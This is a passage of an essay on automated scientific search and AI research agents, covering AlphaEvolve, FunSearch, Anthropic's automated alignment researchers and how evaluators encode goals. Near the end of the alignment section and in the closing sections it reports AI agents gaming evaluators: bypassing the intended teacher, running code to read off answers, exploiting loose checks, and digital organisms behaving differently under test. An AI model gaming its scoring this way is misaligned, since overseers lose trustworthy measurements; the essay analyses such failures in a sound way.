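Liu and colleagues measured four commercial coding agents on 14 problems, running each agent on each problem for five sessions of up to 100 million tokens. Several agents beat the 400-point rate early on, but by the largest budgets all four had fallen below it across all the problems combined. Falling below it means that the next tokens would have been better used on a fresh start, not that the agents did worse than sampling overall. On one packing problem, three medium-length sessions beat both one long session and ten short ones with the same total budget.

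In an old programming contest with the same scoring, the top ten human contestants kept improving for days and overtook both agents in the comparison, which had levelled off. People seemed to keep learning about the problem, while the agents mostly got what they could from their first ideas. The agents used models from roughly the first half of 2026. Zhang and colleagues have since reported steady progress over much longer runs by giving every agent a fresh context, so the limit may have more to do with how agents handle their memory than with how well they judge experiments.

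### Why the choice of problem stays outside these tests

These experiments keep the problem and the score fixed, so a researcher can remove one component, such as the archive, the hints or the Advisor, and measure the effect. On the problems tested so far, the formulation and the language model usually matter more than the selection rule, and showing the model earlier results helps most when single attempts tend to fail. This supports part of the weak claim, because useful search on a fixed problem often doesn't need a separate component for choosing. But removing the selection rule doesn't remove any experimental taste the language model may have.

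The same method can't show who should pick the problem, because results on different problems have no common score. For example, one system might work on packing the 26 circles as instructed, while another decides that problem isn't worth the time and proves something about cap sets instead.

The problems in these experiments are also an unusual sample. Researchers picked them because they have fast evaluators and room for improvement, and several come from the list on which AlphaEvolve had already done well. Tsoukalas and colleagues came closer to testing a whole field when they ran their agent on every Erdős problem that volunteers had translated into Lean. It solved nine of 353, or about 2.5%. But Erdős and his collaborators had already chosen which questions were interesting, and the volunteers had decided what they meant. For two of the problems, the agent first proved a version that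 used the wrong notion of density, and people had to correct the statement before the agent could prove the intended one.

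## Records of use and who chose the problems

Records of real projects show who chose the problem, who wrote the evaluator and, sometimes, what each test cost. In nearly every project up to early 2026, people made the decisions that come before the search loop, as they did for the 26-circle problem. Since then, several groups have let AI agents choose their own questions. Because an AI model judged those questions, these projects are evidence about how well a machine can choose questions, but not about whether search can work without a chooser.

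### FunSearch and Ernest Davis's criticism

FunSearch's creators picked its problems, wrote most of each program and supplied the evaluators. One of the creators, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, had helped prove the best upper bound, 2.756, on how fast cap sets grow with dimension. FunSearch and its creators raised the lower bound to 2.2202, closing about 0.4% of the gap between the two bounds. FunSearch also found a 512-point cap set in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496.

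The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024), in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, thought the excitement about these results was unwarranted. He objected that the language model was never told what problem it was working on, so even an AI with superhuman mathematical ability could not have used that ability. He considered FunSearch one of the least promising ways to apply AI to mathematics, and saw essentially no reason to think that related techniques would help with pressing problems in science and engineering. He also noted that the FunSearch paper didn't say which other problems the team had tried, so readers couldn't tell whether the four it reported were cherry-picked.

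A member of the team sent Davis exact figures for the best run on the relative of the cap set problem. The starting function scored 1,161 points below the optimum. The shortfall was 468 after 840 calls to the language model and 75 after 88,548 calls, and the run reached the optimum after 1,732,100. The first 840 calls therefore closed about 60% of the gap, and the last 95% of the calls closed about 6%. The team also tested the system with hand-written mutations in place of the language model, and that version needed over a million variants to get within 800 points of the optimum. Selection was the same in both versions, so the language model's proposals were far better than blind edits, even though it had no knowledge of the problem.

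AlphaEvolve has made much of Davis's criticism out of date. Its prompts describe the problem and it improves with stronger models, so the model's knowledge of mathematics no longer goes unused. Davis had agreed with the FunSearch team that letting a language model redesign the program around the priority function was unlikely to help, but AlphaEvolve now rewrites whole programs. Google also uses it to improve its own computing systems, which counts against his forecast about engineering.

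His view of the division of labour has held up better. He gave Ellenberg 99.99% of the credit for spotting the symmetry that led to the bound of 2.2202, and he couldn't predict whether such an exchange would happen again. It has happened at least twice. Georgiev and colleagues report that constructions found by AlphaEvolve inspired two papers by their coauthor, the mathematician Terence Tao. In both cases a person again had to see what the construction suggested.

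### AlphaEvolve in mathematics

Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Two outside mathematicians, Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano, suggested most of the problems on which it made discoveries and advised on how to formulate them.

The most famous result concerns matrix multiplication. The ordinary way of multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. It also improved the record for 13 other sizes, such as 3×4 times 4×7, which went from 66 multiplications to 63. For two 3×3 matrices, it only matched the record of 23.

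People supplied the starting program for this task, a standard optimisation routine that searches for multiplication methods. They scored each evolved routine on the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number from different random starts. The second measure rewards a routine that has become more reliable but hasn't yet broken a record. The winning routine resulted from 15 successive changes, including a different optimiser and new penalties that pushed the numbers towards whole or half values. For some sizes, the researchers got better results by adding their own ideas to the starting program.

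When the 48-multiplication method is applied repeatedly to larger matrices, the work grows roughly as n^2.79, compared with n^2.81 for Strassen's. By 2025, other methods for very large matrices already had an exponent of about 2.37, so AlphaEvolve's result matters for small matrices of fixed size.

### AlphaEvolve in data centres and companies

Google's data centres have to assign each computing job to a machine. A machine that has run out of memory can't take more jobs, even if its processors are idle, so poor assignments waste capacity. Engineers asked AlphaEvolve for a function that ranks the available machines for each job, and scored it in a simulator that replayed past workloads. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The function that AlphaEvolve found is

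priority = −(c + m + m/c + c/m).

The sum of the last two terms is smallest when c and m are equal, so the function gives higher scores to machines that the job would use up evenly. A machine with c = m = 0.5 scores −3, while one with c = 0.2 and m = 0.8 scores −5.25. The function only ranks machines that can already run the job, so a bad function could waste capacity but couldn't assign a job to a machine unable to run it. Google tested the function on recent workloads that the search hadn't used, then installed it everywhere. According to Novikov and colleagues, it recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. The evidence is unusually good because measurements after the change agreed with the simulator.

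AlphaEvolve also improved a routine used to train Google's Gemini models. The routine splits large matrix multiplications into tiles, and the evolved rule for choosing tile sizes made it 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did. That cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, and optimizing the routine took days instead of months. In a chip circuit design, AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits, but other software that Google runs later in the process independently made the same saving.

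In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues listed many more uses. AlphaEvolve had improved a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, reducing errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. It had also raised the success rate of a model that finds workable settings for electricity grids from 14% to over 88%. The payments company Klarna had used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models, and a logistics company had used it to improve its routes by 10.4%. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) added in an update to *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* that any customer could use the system from July 2026.

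These uses cover many fields, but most of the candidates are programs that a computer can test. The DNA project, for example, improved software that reads sequencing data, so AlphaEvolve didn't need to run a laboratory. The company's list leaves out how many attempts each result took and what they cost, so it shows that the method is useful but not how often it works.

### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

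Georgiev and colleagues give a fuller record because they report every problem they tried, including those where AlphaEvolve fell short and those they tried only briefly. They took 67 problems from the mathematical literature, some already solved. Most could be turned into a search for an example that improves a bound on some number. AlphaEvolve usually rediscovered the best known example, and in several cases it found a better one. Because they report every problem, Davis's complaint about cherry-picking doesn't apply to their results. The choice of problems still favoured the method, since problems whose solutions can't be scored wouldn't be included.

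Some runs took only a few hours to set up and were also very cheap. The cheapest way to beat the published bound on one problem about functions was to do many runs with a small language model, which cost a few dollars in total. The larger model needed about half as many calls, but it cost about 15 times as much per token read and 30 times as much per token written. On a harder problem, about Nikodym sets, the small model couldn't find the most elaborate constructions.

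A Nikodym set is a collection of points in a finite geometry. Every point of the geometry must lie on a line whose other points all belong to the set, and the aim is to make the set as small as possible. In a plane with q² points, AlphaEvolve's first attempts left out only about q·log q points. It matched the best known size after a hint that a set could leave out about q^(3/2). For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, q^(3/2) is roughly a million points, while q·log q is about 94,000.

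The hint indicated that the current approach was far from the best possible, without giving a construction. Georgiev and colleagues knew this because mathematicians had already proved the result. A small piece of knowledge can therefore redirect a search, but someone working on an open problem may not have it.

The researchers and AlphaEvolve contributed more equally to the three-dimensional version of the problem. AlphaEvolve produced a promising but complicated construction, and the researchers simplified it by hand and used ideas from probability to find a better one. On a related problem, a language model called Deep Think proved that one of AlphaEvolve's constructions worked, and AlphaProof turned the argument into a Lean proof. In four dimensions, the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so people checked it.

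Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve suits problems with a smooth score, where small improvements lead towards a good solution. It excels at finding constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had spent enough time looking for, and they recommend using it on many loosely related problems at once. They consider it the wrong tool where progress requires a deep new idea. They also suggest that mathematicians could use such systems to sort large numbers of problems by difficulty, labelling those the system fails on as "AlphaEvolve-hard". These labels would inform the choice of problems, but mathematicians would still need to judge which problems are important, because difficulty for AlphaEvolve is weak evidence of importance.

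### Nine automated alignment researchers

AI research has fewer clean scores than mathematics, but some of its problems have one. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak AI model teaches a stronger one. The arrangement imitates a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that the teaching recovers:

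PGR = (strong model after teaching − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak teacher).

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the answers right and the strong model would get 80% if it trained on correct answers. A method that brings the strong model to 75% then has a PGR of 0.75.

Two human researchers spent seven days refining four methods from earlier work and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and reached 0.97. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments, shared their findings on a forum, and sent methods to a server that scored them. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. If the two people worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours, around a seventh of the agents' time. The comparison shows that the agents were effective and cheap, but it doesn't isolate the quality of their ideas.

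The best method also worked on new kinds of task, with a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best reached 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the improvement wasn't statistically significant. This was a single trial of one idea with a simple scoring method, so it is weak evidence that the method fails there. Still, the researchers concluded that the agents tended to exploit features specific to their models and data.

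People chose the problem, the models and the score, and they gave each agent a different starting point. One agent was told to use tools for examining a model's internal workings, for example, and another to change the weight given to different training data. These instructions were deliberately vague, but they helped a lot. Without them, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR of less than 0.69, almost three times the human baseline. Requiring the agents to propose ideas, then write a plan and then write code made the results much worse.

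Anthropic suggests that enough quick experiments might make up for a lack of research taste. Its results only partly support this. The agents that worked without a prescribed workflow designed quick tests of their ideas before running thorough ones, which is experimental taste. The agents without separate starting points made less progress because their ideas were too alike. So volume seems to help when the attempts differ and the agents choose sensible tests, and in this experiment people supplied some of the variety.

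Some agents also exploited the evaluator. On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. On a task that involved judging whether code was correct, an agent ran the code and read off the result. The researchers found and disqualified these entries. Anthropic concludes that the main bottleneck in alignment research could shift from thinking of ideas to checking results. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) takes a similar view of science in general, and calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and funders.

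Anthropic says it deliberately picked a problem that was unusually easy to automate. In a later study, Anthropic had automated researchers try to fix ten alignment failures, such as deception and flattery, and again said it chose them partly because they had measurable proxies. Choosing such problems is reasonable when testing a new method, but success on them is weak evidence that the method would work on alignment problems that lack a good proxy.

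### Autoresearch and agents with a broad brief

Autoresearch, a small project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, clearly divides the work between a person and an agent. *Auto-research*, by adlrocha, describes how the person writes a file saying which direction to explore. The agent then edits a training program, trains a language model for exactly five minutes, and measures how well the model predicts held-out text. It keeps the edit if the result improves and otherwise undoes it. It can run about 100 experiments overnight. The changes it keeps suit the user's hardware and, by design, don't carry over to other machines.

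So Autoresearch automates the choice of the next experiment, while a person still chooses the direction. Karpathy said that it wasn't yet novel or ground-breaking research, according to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*. That essay compares entries in a public contest for speeding up the training of a small language model. Two changes from AI systems saved about 1.2% and 0.9% by using faster library routines and combining two operations. Muon, a new training algorithm, gave a 21% speed-up.

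Papailiopoulos (2026) later studied why such agents stop improving. In *Fork-and-Flush*, he found that separate runs of the same agent on the same task often level off at quite different scores, because each run stays within a narrow family of ideas. His remedy is to copy the agent's files into several parallel runs, start each with an empty conversation, and continue from whichever scores highest. Across 13 long tasks, this beat picking the best of several independent runs by 44% on a normalised score, with the same computing budget. The procedure needs a score to compare the runs, but it does not require anyone to judge which ideas are promising.

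A broad brief doesn't guarantee broad exploration either. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), a case study of an agent designing neural networks, lists several directions that the brief named but the agent never tried on its own initiative, including gradually harder training data and learning from a larger model. After one bold idea failed, the agent made safe proposals for several rounds, although its instructions allowed another bold attempt. The case study attributes some of this caution to the agent and some to the workflow, and suggests requiring occasional risky proposals.

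*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested agents on two research questions whose human answers were not yet public. The agents had no trouble using hundreds of GPU hours on real experiments, and their hypotheses resembled the first ideas of the researchers who had worked on the same questions. They produced some minor findings that those researchers considered relevant, but didn't substantively answer either question. They also committed to unpromising approaches too quickly, even though their instructions set a minimum time for early exploration. People had chosen both questions, so the weakness was in experimental taste.

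### When agents choose the question

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) also left part of the choice of problem to an AI. A person set only a broad area, societal problems that researchers can study with open data. A coding agent then wrote at least 12 candidate questions and scored them for qualities such as impact and novelty. Another model criticised the top five, and the agent then picked one, carried out the study on a laptop, and wrote the paper. Fujimura reports all five runs in the final series, though he decided to count the first run only after seeing the results of three later ones.

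All five runs produced a finished paper without any research advice from a person. Their questions included how to sample Swiss fields to track changes in crop diversity, and whether satellite data help match wetlands with similar water conditions. AI reviewers judged the papers to be at or near the level of a conference workshop, and gave them high marks for correctness but low marks for novelty. In 19 of 20 reviews, they thought the study's design made its main answer partly predictable. Because the reviewers were AI models, their marks are only a rough guide to what human scientists would think.

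Small changes to the instructions seem to have greatly affected the agents' choices. In an early run with no set field and no selection procedure, the agent listed two ideas, chose a calculation in probability theory, and finished in 12 minutes, although it had three hours. When the instructions named computer science, the agents studied topics such as caches and document retrieval. In one run, nearly half of the 15 candidates concerned compression, storage and similar topics, apparently because the instructions had limited the agent's own resources. After Fujimura removed the field and added a sentence about societal problems, 14 of 15 candidates were about society. This wasn't a controlled test, because other parts of the instructions changed too, but it suggests that a person can decide most of what the agents consider by writing one sentence of the instructions.

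*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a much larger system called Research City. It has had about ten thousand agents, organised into laboratories that compete for computing time. A person, called the mayor, issues calls for proposals and sets their budgets. The agents may propose a project or decline, and three AI judges rate each proposal for its method, its value and its boldness. A few tens of the roughly 150 proposals received funding.

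The mayor's first direction was to improve the pretraining of language models, without saying how. The agents converged on building a model from a smaller trained one, and one laboratory reported that this reached the same quality with about 30% less computation. Other laboratories in the system have tested the claim and don't all agree. The mayor wrote each later call after reading the laboratories' papers, so a person kept steering while the agents supplied the specific ideas. One call gave no direction, and the agents responded with unrelated topics. Asaria and colleagues haven't yet compared Research City with a simpler way of organising the same agents.

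The broadest trial ran for twelve weeks in 2026 and involved 936 agents from 35 human laboratories. Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026) explains that people set the topics and budgets but weren't supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents reviewed each other's work and often corrected their own claims; in the first laboratory, 20 of 62 did so publicly before publication. The agents had fewer new ideas than human researchers, and Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that they still needed human guidance.

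### Crowding onto the same projects

When many copies of a model choose for themselves, they tend to choose alike. *Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) describes a study by Averroes Labs in which 120 agents each picked an AI safety project. Their choices overlapped about as much as if each agent had picked independently from about 60 equally popular projects. When the agents instead drew projects at random, using weights they had set themselves, the equivalent number of projects rose to about 890. Of the 7,140 possible pairs of agents, about 119 would be expected to pick the same project if there were 60 equally popular ones, compared with about 8 if there were 890.

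For the draw, an agent divides its field into five to ten options and gives each a weight for how promising it looks. It picks one with a random number generator and repeats the process within that option until it reaches a single project. Agents that listed options and then took their favourite were not clearly more spread out than agents with no help, so the randomness made the difference. The model's judgement still sets every weight. Nobody has measured how much quality is lost when the draw sends some agents to their second or third choice.

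Averroes Labs also wrote a web page recommending this method and tested about 50 versions on some 5,300 agents. Among agents running GPT-6 Astra, changing only the title raised the share that followed the method from 4 of 20 to 15 of 16. As in Fujimura's runs, a few words an agent happens to read can change how it chooses its research.

Other evidence also points to a lack of variety. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) found that 37,802 ideas from agents built on six language models clustered more tightly than human papers and rarely posed new questions. Sharing information can make the crowding worse. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026), agents that could see which papers others had selected chose a narrower range of papers, and papers randomly assigned early popularity kept a large advantage.

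This makes novelty search's basic idea more attractive, since a rule that favours difference could counter the crowding. But the agents would need to know what the others were doing, and somebody would have to decide which differences mattered. Random draws avoid both requirements, so they may be an easy substitute for the starting points that people gave Anthropic's agents.

In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Tao also warns that people are using up good open problems faster than new ones appear. Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now trigger enough AI effort to solve it before the original project has reached its potential. Researchers may respond by keeping promising directions to themselves. If well-defined problems become easy to solve, finding problems worth solving becomes a larger part of the work.

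### Who decided, and what a test cost

The table compares these projects. Its prices are based on rates of 5 cents an hour for one ordinary processor and $2 an hour for a GPU.

| Project | Who chose the problem | Who set the score or the test | Who chose the next step | One test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch on cap sets | Its creators | Its creators | A selection rule and a small language model | At most about 20 minutes on one processor, or 2 cents |
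| AlphaEvolve in mathematics | Mathematicians, including outside advisers | The same people | A selection rule and stronger language models | Often 100 to 1,000 seconds, under 2 cents on one processor |
| AlphaEvolve on scheduling | Google | Google | A selection rule and language models | A simulation of past workloads, at an unknown cost |
| Nine alignment researchers | Anthropic | Anthropic | The agents | Unknown, but $22 per agent-hour overall |
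| Autoresearch | The user | Karpathy | The agent | Five minutes on one GPU, about 17 cents |
| Fujimura's runs | The agent, within a person's chosen area | The agent | The agent | At most 30 minutes on a laptop |
| Research City | Agents, usually within a person's chosen direction | Agents | Agents, if AI judges fund them | Model training, at an unknown cost |

The projects in which agents chose the question had no fixed score to improve. Fujimura's agents and those in Research City designed a study and then wrote about what they found, so somebody or something had to judge whether the result was interesting. People had already chosen the problem in the projects that used only a program to score results.

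None of these tests is expensive by the standards of most sciences, and no project on record so far has had a single test that cost as much as a clinical study. At the upper limit for FunSearch, the 1.7 million tests in its best run would have cost about $29,000. AlphaEvolve can handle tests of around 100 computing hours, which would cost $200 each on a GPU. A thousand such tests would cost $200,000, while 1.7 million would cost almost $350 million. They are affordable only because AlphaEvolve needs far fewer samples than FunSearch, partly because of better language models and more informative prompts.

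### Faster progress on well-specified tasks

Two assessments from November 2026 cover a wider range of work than any single project. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

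In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research. None met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Graded against the employee standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

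These findings are compatible, because AI can speed up research a great deal by doing well-specified tasks even if people still have to specify them and interpret the results. METR's estimate covers all the ways AI helps, including ordinary programming, so it isn't a measure of evolutionary search. Epoch's results suggest that the remaining weakness is partly a lack of research taste, but its employees graded the work by a single organisation's standards.

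### Unreported failures and missing comparisons

Published successes are a poor guide to how often a method works. A company that tries AlphaEvolve on a hundred problems and publishes ten successes looks much like one that tries it on ten and succeeds every time. Georgiev et al. and Fujimura avoided this problem by reporting every case in a defined series. Most other accounts come from people who are reporting on their own systems and don't list what they tried.

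It is also hard to know what would have happened without the search. Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that experts could probably have matched some of AlphaEvolve's improvements with more traditional methods. The chip circuit is a rare case where the alternative is known, and the existing software found the same saving. For the DNA and electricity projects, nobody has reported what a team of engineers would have achieved with the same time and computing power.

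The gap is even larger for problem choice, because the records cover only the problems that people chose, and there are no results for the ones they passed over. Tao and Gómez-Serrano may have picked better problems for AlphaEvolve than a random draw from the literature, or their advice on formulation may have mattered more than their choices. A university could find out by giving the same system, budget and support to three sets of problems, one chosen by experts, one by an AI model and one at random. Judging the results would still take years if the aim were important discoveries rather than just improved bounds.

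## Which goals an evaluator contains

The people who write an evaluator decide what counts as better before the search starts, and the search then applies their decision thousands of times. The search may have no goal of its own. The prompts to FunSearch's language model did not identify the problem, its selection rule only compared numbers, and its evaluator only measured the size of a set. The system kept finding larger cap sets even though none of its parts had that goal.

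### Selection and control

Abram Demski, in *Selection vs Control*, argues that people use the word "optimiser" for two things. A selection process tries many options, measures each one and outputs the best. It can return to any option later, and a bad trial wastes only that trial. A control process gets only one run. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which uses its sensors to correct its course as it flies and can't go back to try another route.

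Control doesn't require foresight. Demski counts thermostats as controllers, and a thermostat reacts to the temperature without predicting anything. A chess program is also a controller, because it plays each real game once, but it contains a selection process that searches through many possible continuations before every move. A selection process can also contain a controller, since a clever search has to decide which option to test next and can't take back a wasted test.

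This makes the distinction useful for thinking about expensive research. Demski points out that as the resources needed to test an option go to infinity, selection turns into pure control, because the process has to commit to one untested option. The 26-circle problem is near the selection end, since a search can test every layout it generates. The sponsor who can afford only 30 clinical studies is much closer to pure control.

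Demski classifies natural selection as selection, though he admits that it resembles control in some ways. Each generation has to survive in the real world, and evolution can't return to an extinct ancestor. AlphaEvolve is a purer example of selection, because it can return to any program in its archive and a failed program does no damage. Neither natural selection nor AlphaEvolve's selection rule looks ahead. Genetic mutations don't either, but AlphaEvolve's language model is given a description of the problem and can propose changes because of where they might lead.

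### A goal or a filter

One can reasonably describe a score as a goal, because anyone who knows that AlphaEvolve is maximising the sum of the radii can predict roughly what it will produce, without knowing which language model it uses or how it picks parents. Novikov and colleagues describe the system similarly in their overview, where the human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve works out "How?".

One can also describe the score as a filter, in the way that a coffee filter holds back the grounds without trying to make clear coffee. If the computer that runs the evaluator breaks down, AlphaEvolve's selection rule stops, whereas a mathematician who wanted a better packing would look for another computer. The rule has no plans that depend on the search continuing, so it has no reason to protect the search.

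The score can accurately be described as a goal or as a filter. We can predict which candidates will survive by treating it as a goal, but because it is also a filter, we shouldn't expect the selection rule to resist interference. Neither description covers what the surviving candidates are like, and some of them may have goals even if the process that picked them has none.

Demski quotes a definition on which a system is an optimiser if it searches internally for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, because people designed it to hold water in but it doesn't search for ways to do so. A fixed list of 26 circles is not one for the same reason. The winning program that Lange and colleagues printed is an optimiser. Its code contains a function for the sum of the radii, and it runs for up to 250 rounds, moving circles to make that sum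 larger. So a selection rule with no foresight picked out a program with an explicit objective. The program is harmless because it can only move circles around for a short time.

### The circle evaluator, line by line

The evaluator for the 26 circles is a few lines long, and each line reflects somebody's preference. The most obvious preference is to score a packing by the sum of its radii rather than by another measure. The table compares three valid layouts under three possible scores.

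| Layout | Sum of radii | Area covered | Smallest radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-by-five grid with one small circle in a gap | **2.541** | 0.791 | 0.041 |
| 26 equal circles in a six-by-six grid with ten empty places | 2.167 | 0.567 | **0.083** |
| One circle of radius 0.5, four in the corners and 21 specks of radius 0.001 | 0.864 | **0.878** | 0.001 |

Each layout is best under one score. A search that maximized total area would grow one huge circle and fill the corners with smaller ones, and a search that maximized the smallest radius would make all the circles equal. The selection rule and the language model could be the same in all three searches.

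The next lines check that a packing is valid, which in effect gives overlap an infinite penalty. A programmer could instead subtract a finite penalty for overlap. This would give the search more guidance while its layouts are still invalid, but the size of the penalty would matter. The best known packing has 78 contacts (Agarwal, 2026, *A Power-Diagram Upper Bound for Twenty-Six Variable-Radius Disks in a Square*). If every radius in it grew by a tiny amount δ, the score before the penalty would rise by 26δ. Each contact would become an overlap of at most 2δ, for a total of at most 156δ. If the penalty were less than a sixth of the total overlap, enlarging every circle would therefore raise the net score.

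#### The tolerance

Computers round numbers, so two circles that should just touch may appear to overlap by a billionth. Many evaluators therefore allow a small overlap. *ThetaEvolve* reports that OpenEvolve allows one millionth, ShinkaEvolve one ten-millionth, and AlphaEvolve none. Even differences this small can decide who holds the record.

| Packing | Sum of radii |
|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve, with a small overlap allowed | 2.635983099 |
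| Best known packing, checked exactly | 2.635983085 |
| ShinkaEvolve's packing after shrinking every circle slightly | 2.635982839 |
| ShinkaEvolve, evolved with AlphaEvolve's exact check | 2.635977709 |
| AlphaEvolve | 2.635862760 |

With the allowance, ShinkaEvolve's total is higher than that of any known valid packing. Lange and colleagues made the packing strictly valid by reducing each radius by a hundred-millionth, which put its total slightly below that of the best known packing. The total is still higher than AlphaEvolve's, so their main claim holds. When they ran the search with the exact check from the start, it needed more samples and ended with a slightly lower total. They recommend searching with a relaxed check and repairing the result afterwards, which is sensible as long as the repair is always done.

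A larger allowance would create a loophole. If the evaluator lets circles overlap by t, every radius can grow by t/2, which adds 13t to the score. AlphaEvolve improved on the earlier record by about 0.0019. With an allowance of 0.00015, anyone could have matched that improvement by enlarging the circles in the old packing.

The tolerance can also appear in the guidance given to a search. *SpecEvo* (2026) includes machine-written instructions for a language model to pack 21 circles in a rectangle, keeping any two circles' centres at least as far apart as the sum of their radii minus the tolerance. This makes the tolerance part of the rule, although it was added only to excuse rounding errors.

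For this problem, people can remove the allowance entirely. Agarwal wrote each number in the best known packing as an exact fraction and checked all 429 conditions with whole-number arithmetic. This check determines whether the packing is valid, but not whether it is the best possible. Agarwal also proved that no packing can have a total above 2.717, about 3% more than the best known total, so a better packing may exist.

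#### The number of circles, the clock and the single best result

Fixing the number of circles at 26 is essential because the score would otherwise have no maximum. A grid of n² equal circles has radii that sum to n/2, so 100 circles can reach 5 and 10,000 can reach 50. A search that could add circles would raise its score by filling the square with ever smaller ones. Packomania, an online table of the best known packings, lists totals that rise with every added circle, from 0.5 for one circle to 1.680 for eleven.

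The time limit favors programs that find good packings quickly. *ThetaEvolve* tells the language model that each program has 60 seconds, and its evaluator stops programs after 70. A method that would find a better packing in an hour is of no use under this limit unless it also does well in the first minute. With a limit of one second, the evaluator would probably reject ShinkaEvolve's 250-round program, and explicit placements would have the advantage. With a limit of a day, slow and thorough methods would do better, but each test would take over a thousand times as long.

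The evaluator also scores a program only on the best packing it returns. A program that finds a superb layout once in a hundred runs can beat one that finds a very good layout every time. This is reasonable for a mathematical record, because a packing only has to be found once, but it would be a poor way to choose hospital software, which has to work reliably.

The evaluator also doesn't reward a packing for being understandable. The best packing known has no symmetry, and a mathematician who wanted insight might prefer a slightly worse one with a clear pattern. Georgiev and colleagues changed the score to find such patterns in other problems. In their "generalizer mode", a program has to work for many sizes of a problem and is scored on its performance across all of them, which favours general rules over tricks that suit one size. They also got more general programs by showing AlphaEvolve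 the earlier best solutions only for small sizes, so leaving solutions out of the prompt can also affect the kind of answer the search finds.

### Scores that trade one thing for another

Google's scheduling problem, assigning each computing job to a suitable machine, is harder to score than a packing because it involves more than one resource. A simulator can measure how much of each resource a schedule wastes, but somebody has to decide how much each kind of waste matters. Suppose one schedule wastes 2% of the processors and 6% of the memory, while another wastes 5% and 2%. If the two resources count equally, the second schedule is better, with total waste of 7 points against 8. If processors count three times as much as memory, the first is better, with a weighted total of 12 against 17.

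The score in that project did not include Google's preference for a solution that engineers could read, debug and predict. Novikov and colleagues say this preference was part of the reason Google chose AlphaEvolve, which produced a short piece of code, over deep reinforcement learning, which would have produced a neural network. Restricting the search to candidates of a kind that people can read had a similar effect to adding a score for readability.

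Lange and colleagues give an example where the weights are explicit. Some language models contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. If the router overuses some experts, the others are wasted. ShinkaEvolve searched for a better way to encourage balance during training, in a model with 64 experts, and the score for each candidate was

score = −(L + I), with I = ½ Σᵢ |fᵢ − 1/64|.

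Here L is the model's loss, or prediction error, and fᵢ is the share of tokens that goes to expert i. The imbalance I is the share of tokens that would have to move to make the experts equally busy. Because L and I have equal weight, moving another 1% of tokens to an underused expert offsets a 0.01 increase in loss. A company that cared mostly about accuracy could give I a tenth of the weight, and the search might then keep a different method.

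The winning method added a push for any expert that received less than a thousandth of the tokens. It consistently outperformed the standard method in a model about five times as large, so equal weights seem to have worked well. But the search never tested the weights, because it had to use them to judge every candidate.

### When the score and the intention came apart

Researchers in evolutionary computation have known for decades that a search may satisfy a score in ways the score's designer never imagined. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic et al., 2018) collects many examples. In one, Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for moving quickly over the ground, hoping they would learn to walk or crawl. Evolution instead produced tall, rigid creatures that gained speed by falling over. In another, a program-repair system had to fix a sorting program.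 The test checked only that the output was in order, and the search found a program that always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted.

Charles Ofria wanted to study digital organisms without letting them evolve to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that reproduced too quickly. The population evolved organisms that stopped reproducing when they received the test environment's inputs, then reproduced quickly outside it. Only mutants that happened to behave differently in the two environments survived, without any organism understanding the test or planning to deceive anyone.

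These are evaluator exploits, meaning that the candidates score well because of a flaw in the evaluator. Better proposal generators haven't eliminated them. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in their own set-ups. Some of their problems required a function to be positive everywhere, but the evaluator checked only a finite set of points. The function cos(2000πx), for instance, would pass a check at every multiple of 0.001, where it equals 1, even though it falls to −1 halfway between those points. Other loopholes came from evaluators that relied on cheap, unreliable language models.

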